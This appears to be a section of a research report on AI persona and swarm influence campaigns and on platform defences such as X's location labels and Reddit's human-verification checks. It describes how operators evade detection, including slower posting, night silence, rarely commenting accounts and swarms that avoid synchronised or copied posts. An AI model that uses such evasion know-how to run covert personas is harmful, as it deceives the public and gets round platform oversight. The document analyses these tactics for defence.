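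Operators have had little reason to limit the knowledge their accounts show. They seem to adapt to whatever gets accounts removed, which would explain why accounts now post more slowly and fall silent at night, but no operator is known to have lost an account for showing too much knowledge. The commercial accounts on Reddit were under pressure to show a wider range of interests. Limiting knowledge would also make an account less effective, since a persona that can't follow an argument is unlikely to win it, and an invented journalist has to sound informed to be published.

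The lack of public evidence is only a modest reason to think that operators have never limited a persona's knowledge to avoid detection, or that platforms have never used breadth as a signal. AI companies can't read the prompts that operators give to open models on their own computers, and an instruction to "write like an ordinary person" might limit a persona's knowledge without any investigator thinking it worth reporting. A Reddit spokesman declined to tell The Verge which signals the company uses because he didn't want to help spammers, so outsiders can't rule out that breadth is one of them.

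### X's country labels

Platforms have increasingly turned from what accounts post to who is behind them. On 21 November 2025, X began rolling out "About this account", a feature that shows the country where an account is based, when it joined and how often it has changed its name. Fortune (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, soon identified several popular accounts that posed as Americans interested in politics but were based in Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. These accounts had been among the main spreaders of some misleading claims, such as one that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a presidential debate.

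A foreign location label is good evidence that a persona claiming to live in Ohio is false, but it is no evidence that AI runs the account, because a person abroad who types every word gets the same label.

The data also had errors. Soon after launch, X removed the part of the feature that showed the country where each account was created. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said this information was not fully reliable for old accounts, according to Axios (2025). A false claim that the US Department of Homeland Security ran its account from Israel spread widely, and the department replied that screenshots are easy to forge.

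Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) argues that showing users' locations endangers journalists and activists who have fled their countries and may still be at risk from their governments. Users can show a region instead of a country, an option X offers for places where speech carries penalties, but there appears to be no way to hide the location entirely. X was also developing a warning for accounts that connect through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location and which many dissidents rely on. X says the feature helps people verify who they are reading, and that the company will periodically correct wrong data. Human Rights Watch wants X to either let users opt out or switch the feature off.

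The benefit of the labels is hard to measure. Two Six still counted thousands of covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2026, after the labels appeared, so the labels did not drive them away. The labels may have made some of those accounts less believable, but Two Six did not test this.

### The warning about AI swarms

In January 2026, *Science* published a warning by Schroeder and colleagues about "malicious AI swarms". They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Such agents would avoid mistakes such as contradictory life stories, copied text and synchronised posting.

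Researchers argue that past campaigns failed because people are slow and expensive. In the Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and no effect on opinions or turnout was detected. The researchers predict that AI agents could test many messages and spread the successful ones much faster than staff could, but they present the harms as conditional. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, nobody had shown as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were in wide use.

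The *Science* article recommends several measures:

- Platforms should monitor continuously for coordination that independent users would be unlikely to produce, and submit to public audits.
- Users should be able to switch on "AI shields" that label, demote or hide posts that probably come from a swarm.
- Researchers should test detectors against simulated swarms.
- Policymakers should encourage stronger proof of where accounts come from, including passkeys and anonymous forms of verification.
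- Academic groups and charities should share evidence through an "AI Influence Observatory".
- Platforms should deny revenue to swarm content and publish audited figures on bot traffic, to make manipulation less profitable.

They also consider deploying defensive agents to answer propaganda, but call this perhaps the most dangerous option because a government could use the agents to suppress dissent. Any such agent would have to identify itself and be subject to independent oversight.

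None of these measures involves judging what an account knows. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look at provenance and coordination so that nobody has to decide which posts are true. A test of knowledge would again require someone to mark posts as right or wrong.

Operators are expected to adapt, for instance by training swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements. The TeleTwin experiments suggest that the quietest campaigns are already hard to distinguish from communities that share sources. Political leaders who benefit from manipulation may also block new rules, and badly designed rules could let a government punish the platforms it dislikes.

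### Reddit's checks for a human

In 2025, after the r/ChangeMyView experiment, Reddit first said it would need to know whether users were human, according to Social Media Today. In June 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, acknowledged that automated writing had become harder to tell from human writing, as PPC Land (2026) reports.

Huffman set out the plan in March 2026. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes checks for "rare" accounts that seem "fishy", with restrictions for those that fail. TechSpot gives unusually fast posting as an example of a possible trigger. The first methods were Face ID and passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a person's device and unlocked with a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. Reddit was also considering World ID, a scheme co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scans people with a device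 called the Orb.

Permitted bots now get an "[APP]" label. The label mostly affects accounts that never hid that they were automated, such as moderation tools. Sun and colleagues found that the number of these accounts had been falling since early 2022.

Many objections concerned anonymity. Lakhani (2026), in *Reddit Wants to Verify You Are Human. Its Users May Not Cooperate*, points out that Reddit never asked for real names. Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian agreed that something had to be done about bots, but wrote, "I just don't know how to sell face-scanning to redditors" (quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*).

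Huffman replied that Reddit wants to confirm that there is a person behind an account, "not who that person is". In Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, he says that Reddit prefers outside services that will not tell it a user's real identity, and that they will not learn the user's Reddit name or activity. If the system works as he describes, this answers much of the objection, although one option under consideration was a service that checks government identity documents. Schroeder and colleagues raise two problems that would remain even then: millions of people lack identification, and someone can hijack an account after it has passed the check.

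A passed check shows that a person with a device was present at that moment, but not who writes the posts. If each check takes one minute, an operation with 10,000 accounts would need about 167 hours to pass one for every account, or just over half an hour for each of the 300 staff that the Chinese operation against Takaichi claimed to have. Reddit could make this harder by repeating the checks or limiting how many accounts one device can confirm. The checks should hinder small commercial spammers more, because they have few staff and earn little from each account.

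Reddit does not intend to stop people from posting AI text. Huffman called the practice annoying but said it was part of how people will communicate. Under that policy, unusual breadth of knowledge is at most a reason to ask for a check. The check is not meant to stop a user who passes it from pasting in a chatbot's answers on every subject.

By July, Reddit had introduced the checks for suspicious accounts and was using language models to look for coordinated fake behaviour, according to Engadget. Reddit reported catching about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day and cutting users' exposure to spam by 20%. Engadget says the 20% cut was compared with the previous three months, while The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) says it was compared with a year earlier. The head of a marketing agency whose posts Reddit had been removing told The Star that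 she kept publishing new ones so that chatbots would still find something to cite.

In November 2026, Reddit was still checking only accounts it already suspected, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). The 13 accounts that survived its spam filters in the Zurich experiment belonged to a group that averaged one comment every two days, and an account that comments so rarely might never be checked.
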